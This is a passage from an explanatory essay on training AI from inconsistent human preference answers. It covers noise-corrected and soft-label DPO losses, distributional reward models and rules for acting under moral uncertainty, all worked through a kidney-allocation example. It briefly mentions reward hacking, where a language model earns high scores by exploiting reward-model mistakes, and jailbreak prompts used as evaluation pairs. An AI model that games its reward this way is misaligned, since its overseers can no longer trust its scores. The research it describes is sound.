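On average, this loss equals the standard loss on the labels before any flips. For our participant's ten answers, it is lowest when σ(z) equals the corrected share from Clayton and colleagues' formula, (0.7 − ε) / (1 − 2ε). If ε is 0.2, the fitted preference is 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.833, and the gap z is ln 5, or about 1.61. If ε is 0.3, the fitted preference is 0.4 / 0.4 = 1, which no finite gap can produce.

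Label smoothing is an older remedy, which Eric Mitchell adapted to DPO in 2023. For a label of A, the loss is

−(1 − ε) ln σ(z) − ε ln σ(−z)

The second term now has the opposite sign, which reverses the effect. Smoothing keeps the model from assigning too high a probability to any one label. Smoothing with ε = 0.2 lowers the fitted preference from 0.70 to 0.62.

| Treatment of the ten answers | Fitted chance of A | Score gap |
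|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| All ten labels as they stand, or a soft label of 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Bias correction, ε = 0.1 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Bias correction, ε = 0.2 | 0.833 | 1.61 |
| Bias correction, ε = 0.3 | 1 | No finite gap |
| Majority label only | 1 | No finite gap |

The same answers can therefore yield a mild, firm or total preference for A. The answers don't determine which is right, because every error rate ε from 0 to 0.3 predicts 70% A when combined with its matching corrected preference. If ε is above 0.3, the corrected share would exceed 1, and the corrected loss falls without limit as the gap grows.

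Smoothing a single label of A with ε = 0.3 gives the same loss as a soft label of 0.7. One developer may choose 0.3 as a guess at the error rate across the whole dataset, while another may choose 0.7 because a person picked A seven times in ten. Only the second developer would use a different number for a pair on which the person always gives the same answer.

### Where the error rate could come from

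Estimating ε from a person's inconsistency, instead of guessing it, gives an ε of 0.3 for a steady 70/30 split, as in the true-and-error model. The correction then turns the split into certainty.

The easy kidney pairs give a very different estimate of ε, since response instability on them was about 1%. With ε at 0.01, the corrected preference is 0.704, almost the same as the raw share. The lower estimate would be the better default if errors were mostly misreadings and wrong clicks, though people may well make more of these on complicated pairs.

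In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model a careless annotator as one who, on each item, either answers according to the true preference probability or tosses a coin. An ε of 0.2 corresponds to tossing a coin on 40% of items, and an ε of 0.3 to 60%. Those rates are hard to believe of people who answer easy pairs almost perfectly in the same session. Liu and colleagues propose monitoring annotators by their self-consistency, since preference data has no true labels to check against. This check, like the repeated items that Ghafouri and colleagues propose, needs easier pairs than ours, or a great many hard ones, to tell a careful annotator from a guesser.

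Ray Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their proofs that ε is known, but in practice they try several values and keep the one that works best. In their theory, a developer needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many noisy labels as clean ones to reach the same guarantee, which is 2.8 times as many at an ε of 0.2 and 25 times as many at 0.4.

### Experiments with injected flips

In their main experiment, a language model learned to continue movie reviews in a positive tone. An automatic sentiment classifier supplied the true preferences, and the researchers kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than a margin. They then flipped 40% of the labels at random. After 1,000 training steps, the average sentiment score, out of about 1, was 0.88 with ordinary DPO, 0.83 with label smoothing and 0.99 with the bias-corrected loss, which matched DPO trained on clean labels. When they trained a separate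 reward model instead, the scores were 0.78, 0.87 and 0.94, in the same order, so label smoothing raised the score there but lowered it in DPO.

This shows that the correction can undo a known kind of damage. It is weak evidence about human inconsistency, because the experiment guaranteed that the inconsistent labels were noise. The classifier was never uncertain, there were no borderline reviews, and labels were flipped regardless of the reviews' content.

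Their second experiment used people's choices between chatbot replies, with no injected flips. An ε of 0.1 worked best for the corrected loss. On a seven-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 as the judge, the corrected loss improved the win rate over the starting model by 51%, compared with 46% for DPO and 39% for smoothing. This evidence is more relevant, but it doesn't show that 10% of the labels were errors. The corrected loss also makes the model respond more strongly to every label, which may have helped by itself. The researchers also ran smoothing at the ε they had picked for their own method.

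Real mistakes are probably more common on some items than on others. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each pair's label was flipped, based on the length of the replies, how predictable their wording is and how far apart the model scores them. They hold that noise usually comes from outside the person's judgment, for instance from distraction or label tampering.

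The table shows how often a small model trained on one dataset, UltraFeedback, predicted the correct label on clean test pairs.

| Method | No injected flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68% | 59% | 52% |
| Label smoothing | 67% | 59% | 54% |
| Bias correction with one error rate | 70% | 62% | 48% |
| Flip probability for each pair | 73% | 70% | 71% |

The correction with a single error rate ended up below chance because these flips weren't uniform. Xu and colleagues used a logistic model of the replies' features to choose which labels to flip, and the winning method uses the same kind of model to find them. Before injecting the flips, they also removed the pairs with the closest scores, on which people are most likely to be in doubt. In the first column, which is the fairest test of real labels, the new method was 2.3 points more accurate than its best rival (another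 robust method, not in the table), but its outputs won no more often than DPO's.

The method also allows flip probabilities above one half, which make training push toward the answer the person did not give. At exactly one half, the pair has no effect on training. For our participant, a flip probability of 0.7 and a complete preference for B would fit the ten answers as well as anything in the earlier table.

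### Estimating reliability for each annotator

Errors may also depend on who is answering. In *RE-PO*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) give each annotator a reliability score, which is the probability that their label matches a hidden noise-free preference. The algorithm repeatedly calculates how likely each label is to be correct, given the model's current prediction and the annotator's reliability, then retrains the model with these probabilities as weights. It also resets each annotator's reliability to the average of these probabilities across their labels.

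Suppose we apply the procedure to our participant's ten answers alone, starting from even odds. It converges on a preference of about 0.74 if the initial reliability is 0.9, the researchers' setting, and about 0.79 if it is 0.75. Both results predict 70% A, so which one the procedure reaches depends on the initial reliability. In a real dataset, data from other pairs and annotators would narrow the estimate. Cao and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers true reliabilities, but only if the model already predicts the true preferences perfectly.

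They also tested the algorithm on real disagreement in MultiPref, a dataset with labels from 227 people. Without any artificially flipped labels, it raised one model's win rate against reference outputs from 39% to 44% and another's from 26% to 29%, according to an AI judge. Reweighting annotators therefore seems useful in practice. But the algorithm estimates a person's reliability from how well their labels fit what the model has learned from everyone, so an annotator with a firm minority view can look unreliable even if their answers are consistent.

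Asking the same person twice avoids that problem. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a study of what robots should do in social situations, repeats the same 20 scenarios to every participant. When the researchers combine people's answers, they weight each participant by the share of their decisions that stayed the same. People who consistently disagree with the majority keep their full weight, but people in doubt lose some. If all 20 scenarios were as hard for our participant as the kidney pair, their weight would be about 0.58, compared with 1 for someone whose answers never change. That lower weight would apply even to questions on which our participant is certain.

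In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot replies, then compared them again three days later. They favored the same reply both times in 68% of 75 comparisons, and in 59% (17 of 29) of those where they had first called one reply "slightly better". The researchers therefore tested their models only on comparisons in which people had called one reply "much better". This makes the test less noisy, but a model could pass it while giving very different scores to replies that people find close.

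### Soft labels as targets and as weights

Furuta and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, start from the graded reading. They define a soft label as an estimate of the true probability that people prefer one output, such as the share of raters who chose it. The obvious way to use it is as a target, with the smoothing formula and a separate number for each pair. They propose a different loss, in which s is the soft label for the preferred output:

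−ln σ((2s − 1)z)

For a soft label of 0.7, the multiplier 2s − 1 is 0.4. When the two answers have equal scores, both losses push the gap toward A with the same force. The smoothing loss stops pushing once the predicted chance that A is preferred reaches 70%, but the new loss never stops, so the final preference for A has no upper limit. In the new loss, the label sets a weight on answer A. At 0.5 that weight is zero, so the model learns nothing from a pair on which someone is evenly split.

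Using the label as a weight worked better. On a dataset of plans for everyday activities, models trained with the new loss beat GPT-4's plans 72% of the time, compared with 66% for ordinary DPO on majority labels and 36% for soft labels as targets. But models trained on soft labels as targets were the best on average at predicting which output the rater would prefer. Furuta and colleagues explain that fitting preferences accurately and producing good text are different goals. A language model usually gives its most likely output, which may be mediocre even if the model matches the data closely.

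The soft labels in these experiments came from a language model, PaLM 2-L, rather than from a person's inconsistent answers, and the same model judged the results. Most soft labels on the standard datasets were above 0.95, so the researchers also had to construct pairs with closer preferences. A win rate rises when a model gives the favored answer, so if a person gave the other answer 30% of the time, the win rate can't show whether the model has preserved that split.

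Even with a graded target, the trained model may not reproduce our participant's split. In theory, training multiplies the model's starting odds of A over B by e raised to the score gap divided by β. With β at 1, a gap of 0.85 turns even odds into 70/30. With β at 0.1, which worked best for DPO in the experiments on everyday plans, the odds become about 4,800 to 1. A developer who wants the AI's answers to reflect our participant's hesitation therefore can't rely on the graded target alone.

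Later work with human votes grades preferences by how much annotators disagree. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses the fraction of annotators who preferred a reply, although some of its data uses votes from reward models instead. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses agreement among four annotators to estimate how strong a preference is, which raised accuracy on a standard test of reward models by 3.0 points. Using annotators' own ratings of a preference as slight or clear raised accuracy by only 0.6 points, which could be due to chance. None of these projects builds soft labels from one person's repeated answers, although the same loss function would work with them.

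The standard loss would still capture only part of the information in such answers. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that a model with one score per output can express disagreement only by shrinking the gap between scores. A participant torn between two strong claims to a kidney would get the same gap of 0.85 as one who sees little difference between the patients.

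## Reward models that output a distribution

An ordinary reward model gives each output a single score, while a distributional reward model assigns a probability to each possible score. For a recommendation to give patient A the kidney, an ordinary model might output 5, and a distributional model might output an even chance of 0 or 10. Both average 5, but only the distribution could describe someone torn between two views of A's claim.

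Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proposed training language-model reward models this way in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). They start from hidden context, which is anything that affects a person's answer but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples include who answered, what day it was, which criterion the person had in mind, and random error. In the kidney case, hidden context could be which moral view our participant finds more compelling that day, or a column they misread. The framework therefore doesn't depend on whether inconsistent answers are noise or moral uncertainty.

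### How ordinary training combines hidden contexts

Siththaranjan and colleagues write the value of option a in hidden context z as u(a, z). In each context people choose the option with the higher value, and the training data show only how often each option wins. They prove that ordinary training then ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins.

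The proof assumes that data is unlimited, every pair of options is compared equally often, and the model can fit any set of scores. Minimizing the loss then makes each option's predicted number of wins equal its actual number, apart from a small correction if the developer penalizes large scores. Options with higher scores have more predicted wins, so the option with the most actual wins gets the highest score.

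One of their examples can be restated as a choice between three patients who need the same kidney. Giving it to A is worth 10 on 60% of days and 0 on the rest. Giving it to B is worth 3 on 90% of days and 1 on the other 10%, and on all of those low days giving it to A is worth 0. Giving it to C is always worth 2.

| Patient | Average value | Wins against the other two | Average share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|
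| A | 6.0 | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 2.8 | 40% against A, 90% against C | 65% |
| C | 2.0 | 40% against A, 10% against B | 25% |

Ordinary training puts B first, although A has more than twice B's average value and wins most of their direct comparisons.

An ordinary reward model ranks options correctly if the variation is independent and follows the same distribution for every option, as when people make errors of a uniform size. This result also requires a mild condition that Siththaranjan and colleagues state. The model can rank options incorrectly when hidden context matters more for some options than for others, as it would if our participant had serious doubts about A's claim and few about B's.

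### Two versions and a test with conflicting criteria

The mean-and-variance version outputs a mean score, μ, and a standard deviation, s, for each option. The chance that people prefer A to B is

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. This is Thurstone's law with the correlation r set to zero. The categorical version assigns a probability to each of ten evenly spaced scores. To predict a choice, it adds up the probabilities of all the combinations in which A scores higher, plus half the probability of a tie.

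For their main experiment, Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset of people's choices between chatbot replies, half about which reply was more helpful and half about which was less harmful. The criterion was easy to guess from the prompts, so to make it a hidden context, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion.

They measured its effect with r², the share of the variation in scores that the reply explains. In the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 for helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for the mixture. The categorical version showed the same pattern, with values of 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

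They also tested the models on 187 pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. Each pair had one safe and one harmful reply. The table shows the results for models trained on the mixture.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, using the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
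| Mean and variance, using the 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, using the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, using the 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from judging each reply by the bottom of its distribution, which is low when a reply does well on one criterion and badly on the other. Learning a distribution did not help by itself, since both versions scored the harmful reply higher more often than the ordinary model did when the researchers used only the means.

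The experiment shows that a model can detect a conflict between two considerations even when the data doesn't label them. A model could detect the same kind of conflict in the answers of a person torn between two moral views. But r² was below 1 even with a single criterion, and the remaining spread could come from noise, disagreement or doubt.

### Quantiles and overlapping distributions

The normal distribution has one peak, so it fits poorly when people either love or hate a reply. In *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, Dorka (2024) instead estimates 19 percentiles of the distribution, from the 5th to the 95th. To estimate the 90th percentile, the method penalizes a prediction that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. The best prediction is then the score that 90% of ratings fall below.

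Dorka applies the method to ratings of 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and truthfulness. A second network weights the attributes according to the prompt, and the model averages them percentile by percentile. This averaging can preserve a split among the ratings of one attribute, but it can erase a conflict between attributes, which is the more natural picture of moral doubt. For example, if a reply is certain to score 1 on helpfulness and 0 on safety, and the two have equal weight, every percentile averages to 0.5 and the model outputs 0.5 with no uncertainty.

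Dorka's model scored 91.2 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 90.8 for a similar model that outputs single scores. Dorka suspects that the first model handles conflicting labels better, but the difference in scores is small, and Dorka left training on several conflicting labels for the same reply to future work.

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) keeps the logistic formula but gives each score a normal distribution. To predict the chance that people prefer one output to another, the model averages the logistic function over the distribution of the gap between their scores. The researchers measure an output's uncertainty as the average overlap between its score distribution and those of other outputs. During training, they subtract a multiple of this uncertainty from the output's mean score.

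The measured uncertainty rose as more of the training labels were reversed, up to half of them, and then fell, as it should. A language model trained with the penalty reached a maximum win rate of 54.7% against GPT-4o's replies, according to an AI judge, compared with 49.1% for one trained with an ordinary reward model. Its performance also peaked later, after 960 training steps instead of 640.

But the overlap is a poor measure of a person's doubt. Two identical distributions overlap completely no matter how narrow they are, so two patients would get the maximum overlap even if the person were certain that their claims were exactly equal.

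### Spread that more data would remove

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so better data or models can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation that would remain even with them. Asking our participant the kidney question repeatedly reduces an AI's epistemic uncertainty about the odds of each answer, but the 70/30 split remains. Siththaranjan and colleagues aim to capture aleatoric uncertainty, and state that their distributions need not narrow to a point even with infinite data.

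The measure Sun and colleagues use responds to both kinds of uncertainty. It rose with contradictory labels and was also higher for mathematical, legal, Chinese and Japanese material than for ordinary chat. A developer therefore can't tell from a high value whether collecting more labels would help.

Collecting more labels from a person doesn't remove their moral doubt, so the doubt counts as aleatoric uncertainty for an AI that can only repeat the question. For the person, it may be closer to epistemic uncertainty. Our participant might resolve it by thinking harder about what A's dependent would lose, or by hearing a good argument, though reflection could also deepen the doubt.

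| Source of the spread | Would more answers to the same question reduce it? | What else might reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI has seen too few answers | Yes | Answers to similar questions |
| The person makes slips | No | A clearer layout or a chance to review |
| The person is unsure of the facts | No | More information about the patients |
| The person is morally uncertain | No | Reflection or new arguments |
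| Different people hold different views | No | Giving the model each person's identity |

The last row shows that the boundary between the two kinds depends on the model's inputs. If a developer tells the model who is answering, it can then predict disagreement between people.

### Turning a distribution back into one reward

The usual training methods need one number for each output. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive two ways to get it from a distribution of scores r:

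optimistic reward = β ln E[e^(r/β)]

pessimistic reward = −β ln E[e^(−r/β)]

E means the average over the distribution. The constant β comes from standard training, where it sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model's behavior. The optimistic formula comes from treating e^(r/β) as the chance that an output is a success and averaging over the possible scores. The pessimistic formula comes from imagining an adversary who shifts probability toward low scores, with a penalty of β for each unit of distance from the original distribution. When β is small, the adversary can shift the distribution with little penalty.

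Suppose recommending A scores 1 if dependents and waiting time should decide, which has probability 0.7, and 0 if years of life should, which has probability 0.3. With β at 1, the average inside the pessimistic formula is 0.7 × e^(−1) + 0.3 ≈ 0.558, so the formula gives −ln 0.558 ≈ 0.58.

| β | Optimistic reward | Average score | Pessimistic reward | Average minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
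| 10 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.12 | −0.35 |

Earlier researchers trained several reward models and combined their scores by taking the average, the minimum, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. All three rules follow from the pessimistic formula, which approaches the average as β grows and the minimum as β shrinks toward zero. For a normal distribution, it equals the average minus the variance divided by 2β. When only two scores are possible, the variance rule can be far too pessimistic. In the bottom row, it gives a reward below any score the recommendation could receive. Dorka's cautious training rule averages −e^(−λr), which ranks outputs exactly as the pessimistic reward does when λ is 1/β.

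A developer still has to choose how cautious to be, although Hahami and colleagues present β as a principled setting for the amount of caution. They use the same β for the training penalty and the adversary's penalty only for simplicity, and acknowledge that the two need not be equal.

They intend the formula to prevent reward hacking, in which a language model learns to get high scores by exploiting the reward model's mistakes instead of giving better answers. They write that the variance has to track epistemic uncertainty for this to work. If the 0.3 in the example is the chance that the reward model has misjudged the recommendation, more data should eventually move the pessimistic reward close to 0 or 1. If it is the participant's credence that years of life should decide, the pessimistic reward will stay reduced however much data the developer collects. Training would then keep steering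 the AI away from options on which the person is torn. An argument about faulty reward models doesn't justify that, though it might be a reasonable way to hedge between moral views.

### A confident tie or deep doubt

Preference data may not be enough to determine how wide the distributions are. In the mean-and-variance version, the chance of choosing A over B depends only on the gap between the means divided by the combined standard deviation, √(s_A² + s_B²).

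| Gap between the means | Combined standard deviation | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 50% |
| 0 | 10 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 70% |
| 5 | 9.5 | 70% |

A 50/50 split fits both someone who is sure that the patients have equal claims (first row) and someone who is deeply unsure about their claims (second row). The logistic formula that Sun and colleagues use doesn't remove the ambiguity, since a 70% preference fits either a gap of 0.85 with no spread or a gap of 2 with a combined standard deviation of about 3.4.

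Comparisons with other patients help somewhat. Suppose A's mean is 1 above that of patient C, whose standard deviation is 0.1. A would almost always beat C if A's standard deviation were also 0.1, but only about 69% of the time if it were 2. Still, Fang and colleagues prove that no set of pairwise choices can determine the overall scale, because multiplying every mean and standard deviation by ten would leave all the predicted choices the same.

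They solve this by asking two further yes-or-no questions about each output on its own, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good. The thresholds for these answers provide a scale for the scores, which comparisons don't. Suppose the thresholds are at scores of 0 and 1. An output that passes the first 84% of the time and the second 50% of the time has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1. If it passed the first 98% of the time, its mean would still be 1 but its standard deviation would be about 0.5.

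In one experiment, this raised accuracy on RewardBench to between 78% and 82%, compared with 73% for an ordinary mean-and-variance model. But the extra labels came from another reward model or from language models acting as judges, so some of the improvement may come from what those models had already learned about good replies. The improvement also doesn't show that the estimated spreads match how unsure any person is.

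Even thresholds don't remove the assumption that the two scores vary independently. Suppose our participant scores A at 10 and B at 0 on 70% of days, and the reverse on the rest. A categorical model that treats the scores as independent could give A a 70% chance of scoring 10 and B a 30% chance. If each tie counts as half a win, the model would correctly predict that A wins 70% of the time. But it would also predict that the patients tie on 42% of days, although the participant sees a clear winner every day.

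Comparisons also cannot always show which option is better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two cases in which option A is always worth 0. Option B is equally likely to be worth 3 or −1 in the first case, and 1 or −3 in the second. Its average value is therefore 1 in the first case and −1 in the second, but people choose B half the time in both, so no training method that uses only these choices could distinguish the cases.

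### Whose variation the spread describes

The training data determine what a distribution can mean, and most of the data combine many people.

| Method | Where the variation comes from | What the spread can include |
|---|---|---|
| Siththaranjan and colleagues | One label per pair, half from GPT-3.5 | Conflicting criteria, disagreement and noise |
| Dorka | Ratings of many different replies | Disagreement, noise and differences between replies that the model misses |
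| Sun and colleagues | Labels from four preference datasets, some deliberately reversed | Contradictory labels and unfamiliar material |
| Fang and colleagues | Split votes from several people or language models | Disagreement and each voter's own wavering |
| Hahami and colleagues | Several reward models, or one with a range of plausible settings | The AI's own lack of knowledge |

None of these methods uses repeated answers from one person to the same question. In the first four, disagreement between people and wavering within a person end up in the same spread. The two parts add up in a simple way. If person i chooses A with probability pᵢ, and p is the average across everyone, then

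p(1 − p) = variance of pᵢ across people + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The first term on the right measures disagreement between people, and the second measures wavering. When 70% of all answers favor A, the two terms add up to 0.21. Separating them requires a second independent answer from each person. The average flip rate between the two answers is twice the second term, so with a flip rate of 26%, wavering accounts for 0.13 and disagreement for 0.08.

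### Models that separate people from their wavering

Some models separate differences between annotators from random noise. *Parsimonious Mixed-Effects HodgeRank for Crowdsourced Preference Aggregation* (2016) describes one with separate components for a common ranking, each annotator's deviation from it, and random noise. *PEBS* (2026) adjusts a reward model's scores separately for each annotator and pulls the adjustments toward the group's average.

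*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives each type of user a separate reward function and adds logistic choice noise. The paper shows that a developer can't learn the average reward across types from anonymous labels. Pairing each label with another from the same user allows an approximate correction.

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, have each person compare the same two options several times, because one answer each is not enough to identify the option that is better on average, even with unlimited numbers of people. Suppose 30% of people value A more than B by 1 unit and 70% value B more than A by 0.3. A is better on average, by 0.09. If a gap of 1 unit corresponds to 5 on the logistic scale, A wins only about 43% of single comparisons, because the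 choice frequencies understate how strongly the minority cares.

Repeated answers show how strong each person's preference is. One of Aiyer and Shao's methods converts the counts into sums of fractions. Seven choices of A and three of B give

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/7) − (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) ≈ 0.76

on the logistic scale. For people who choose A 70% of the time, this estimate averages 0.40 with one answer each, 0.60 with two, 0.80 with five and 0.84 with ten, close to the true gap of 0.85. The number of repetitions needed to rank the options correctly grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average value between any two options. Even a few would be a change from current practice, though. In early 2024, a public site for comparing chatbots had collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three each.

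The last two models separate disagreement from wavering, but they treat all wavering as noise around a fixed preference, so moral doubt would appear as a mild preference. Aiyer and Shao also assume that they know the size of the noise and that repeated answers are independent. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that some wavering may also come from changes in the person's state, which developers rarely have a record of.

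Ghafouri and colleagues argue that adding parameters to a noise model is not enough, because a single noise distribution hides the difference between an answer with no preference behind it and one that holds only under a certain framing.

A developer could combine repetition with the two thresholds that Fang and colleagues use by asking our participant in several sessions whether each patient's claim is at least moderate and whether it is strong. If the ratings stay the same but the participant's choices between the patients vary, the choice is probably a close call. Ratings that change between sessions would be evidence against a close call, but either slips or doubt could cause the changes, so the developer would still need confidence ratings.

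## How an AI should act on a person's split answers

An AI that helps allocate a kidney must recommend A or B, or leave the choice to someone else. If our participant's 70/30 split reflects moral doubt, the AI needs a rule for acting on it. Philosophers have mostly studied such rules for people acting on their own doubt.

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) allows a moral theory to be a view about a single consideration, such as whether killing is as bad as letting die, so the participant's two views about kidneys qualify. On the first view, the choice is based on dependents and waiting time, and A is better by 1 unit. On the second, it is based on years of life, and B is better by 4 units. For now, both views are assumed to use the same unit.

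### Following the likeliest view or the expected value

The simplest rule is to follow the most likely view. If a person chose A seven times out of ten, the AI would choose A whether the three choices of B were errors or signs of doubt, so a developer using this rule would not need to know which.

But this rule ignores the stakes. The AI would still choose A if the credences were 0.51 and 0.49 and B were better by 1,000 units on the second view. The result can also depend on how the AI divides up the views. Suppose the credence of 0.7 consists of 0.25 for the view that only dependents matter, 0.25 for the view that only waiting time matters, and 0.2 for a view that combines them. The view that years of life decide, at 0.3, is now the most likely, so the AI switches to B although the participant's beliefs haven't changed. The AI could instead choose the option most likely to be right, which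 is still A because all three smaller views favor it, but this rule also ignores the stakes. *Why maximize expected choice-worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord, 2020) calls the two rules "My Favorite Theory" and "My Favorite Option" and argues against both.

They favor maximizing expected choiceworthiness, which is also the default rule in *Moral Uncertainty*. For each action, the AI multiplies its choiceworthiness on each view by the credence in that view, adds up the results and picks the action with the highest total. Suppose action A is better than B by 1 on the first view and worse by 4 on the second. If p is the credence in the first view, A's expected advantage over B is p × 1 − (1 − p) × 4, which is positive only if p is above 0.8.

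| Explanation of the 70/30 split | Credence in the first view | A's expected advantage | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each answer is a draw from a steady credence | 0.70 | −0.50 | B |
| The same, but 20% of answers are slips | 0.833 | 0.17 | A |
| A settled view, with slips in 30% of answers | 1 | 1 | A |

The middle row uses the noise-corrected preference from the training methods above. If the whole split is noise, the AI should choose A however large the stakes are on the second view, because that view has no credence. If the first view has a credence of 0.70, the AI should choose B once B's advantage on the second view is more than about 2.3 times A's advantage on the first. At a credence of 0.833, B's advantage must be more than five times A's. When the ratio is between 2.3 and 5, the recommendation depends on the error rate the developer assumes.

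An AI may also be unsure whether the person is settled on the first view and sometimes slips, or is steadily unsure, with a credence of 0.7 in that view. If the AI gives the first explanation probability q, its average credence in the first view is 0.7 + 0.3q. This exceeds 0.8, the threshold for recommending A with these stakes, when q is above one third. So a developer who thinks there is a 40% chance that the inconsistency is just error should have the AI recommend A.

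These calculations assume that the participant chose the answer that seemed right without weighing the stakes. If they had weighed the stakes and chosen A 70% of the time with some random error, the split would suggest that A has the higher expected value for them. Weighing the stakes again would count them twice and could wrongly change the recommendation from A to B. To check, a researcher could ask participants how bad it would be to choose A if years of life are what matters, and whether they considered this when they answered.

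### Finding a common scale

The figure of 4 units is harder to justify than the credences. MacAskill and colleagues point out that some theories rank actions but don't measure how much better one is than another, and that others leave some actions unranked. Even two theories with precise numbers may share no unit. MacAskill and colleagues recommend different rules depending on which comparisons the theories allow.

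Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) face this problem in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* when they turn expected choiceworthiness into a reward for training an AI. If one theory's scores are in utils and another's are in micro-utils, the second has far too much influence. They propose that a theory's influence should be proportional to its credence and independent of its scale.

One way to do this is to divide each view's scores by their standard deviation. If the AI uses only these two patients' scores, A's lead of 1 on the first view and B's lead of 4 on the second both become two standard deviations. A then wins whenever the AI's credence in the first view is above one half, so the stakes no longer matter.

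Ecoffet and Lehman instead average the variance over all the situations the AI encounters. If leads of about 1 are normal on both views and this pair is a rare exception, the ratio stays close to 4 to 1 and B wins at a credence of 0.7. The right choice for these two patients then depends on which other patients the AI expects to see. This is odd, but without some comparison across situations, the AI can't tell an important case from a minor one.

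Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, combine three language models they trained on examples meant to reflect utilitarianism, deontology (the view that acts are right if they follow moral rules) and virtue ethics. They normalize over the available options because a representative set of options is hard to choose. With two options and equal credence in each theory, their method amounts to a majority vote among the models.

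Another approach avoids a common scale through bargaining. In a moral parliament, an idea from philosopher Nick Bostrom, each view gets delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates negotiate. Ecoffet and Lehman's "Nash voting" is similar but simpler. They train a separate agent for each view and give every agent the same voting budget for a series of decisions. The program multiplies each agent's votes by the credence in its view, and the action with the highest total wins.

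In a single decision, both agents would spend their whole budgets and A would win by 0.7 to 0.3. Over several decisions, the second view's agent can save its budget for a case where years of life matter a great deal. To be sure of outvoting it then, the first view's agent must spend 0.3/0.7, or 43%, of its own budget. It can do this only twice, so the second view should sometimes prevail. This might suit a torn participant, since most kidneys would go to patients like A and some to patients like B, ideally those with the most years to gain.

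Ecoffet and Lehman describe two faults in Nash voting. Agents have no reason to hold back votes when little is at stake for them, and a compromise that isn't any view's first choice can't win. Suppose patient A scores 10 on the first view and 0 on the second, patient B scores 0 and 10, and patient C scores 8 on both. With credences of 0.7 and 0.3, C has the highest expected choiceworthiness, at 8 compared with 7 for A and 3 for B, but Nash voting would never choose C.

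### When a rare answer has enormous stakes

Maximizing expected choiceworthiness can let a view with very little credence determine the choice, a problem known as fanaticism. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a firefighting robot that can reach only one of two rooms. The right room contains one collapsed person, and there is a 50% chance that four people are behind the closed door of the left room. The robot has a credence of 0.99 in a utilitarian theory that scores the left room −1 and the right room −2. Its remaining 0.01 is in a theory with a near-absolute duty to save anyone in immediate danger, which scores the left room −10,000 and the right room −1,000. The expected scores are about −101 for the left room and −12 for the right, so the robot goes right, even though it has 0.99 credence in the theory that favors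 going left.

Fanaticism is a particular danger for an AI that treats the frequency of an answer as a credence. In the kidney studies, people gave their less common answer about 1% of the time even on easy pairs, and many of those answers were probably careless mistakes. If an AI treated them as a credence of 0.01 in a view with enormous stakes, a few wrong clicks could decide who gets a kidney. Treating very rare answers as noise is safer, unless the person can give a reason for them.

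Szabo and colleagues propose two alternatives. One ranks each action by its median score, weighted by credence. They prove that this rule is never fanatical, but in our participant's case it overcorrects, because it ignores a view with 30% credence as completely as one with 1%. The first view has more than half of the credence, so A would win even if B were better by four million units on the second view.

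The other alternative is a trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest scores before averaging. Suppose the AI trims 10% of the credence from each end. A view with a credence of 0.01 then has no influence. In the kidney case, A's trimmed average is (0.6 × 1)/0.8 = 0.75 and B's is (0.2 × 4)/0.8 = 1, so B still wins. Trimming 20% from each end gives A 0.83 and B 0.67, so A wins. The developer still has to decide how much to trim, but light trimming seems better for split answers, because it removes the influence of occasional slips while a doubt that shows up in three answers out of ten keeps some influence.

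### Asking the participant again

If the decision can wait, the AI can ask more questions. Suppose the participant has a settled view and each answer independently has a 70% chance of matching it. The majority of five answers then matches that view about 84% of the time, and the majority of twenty-one matches it 97% of the time.

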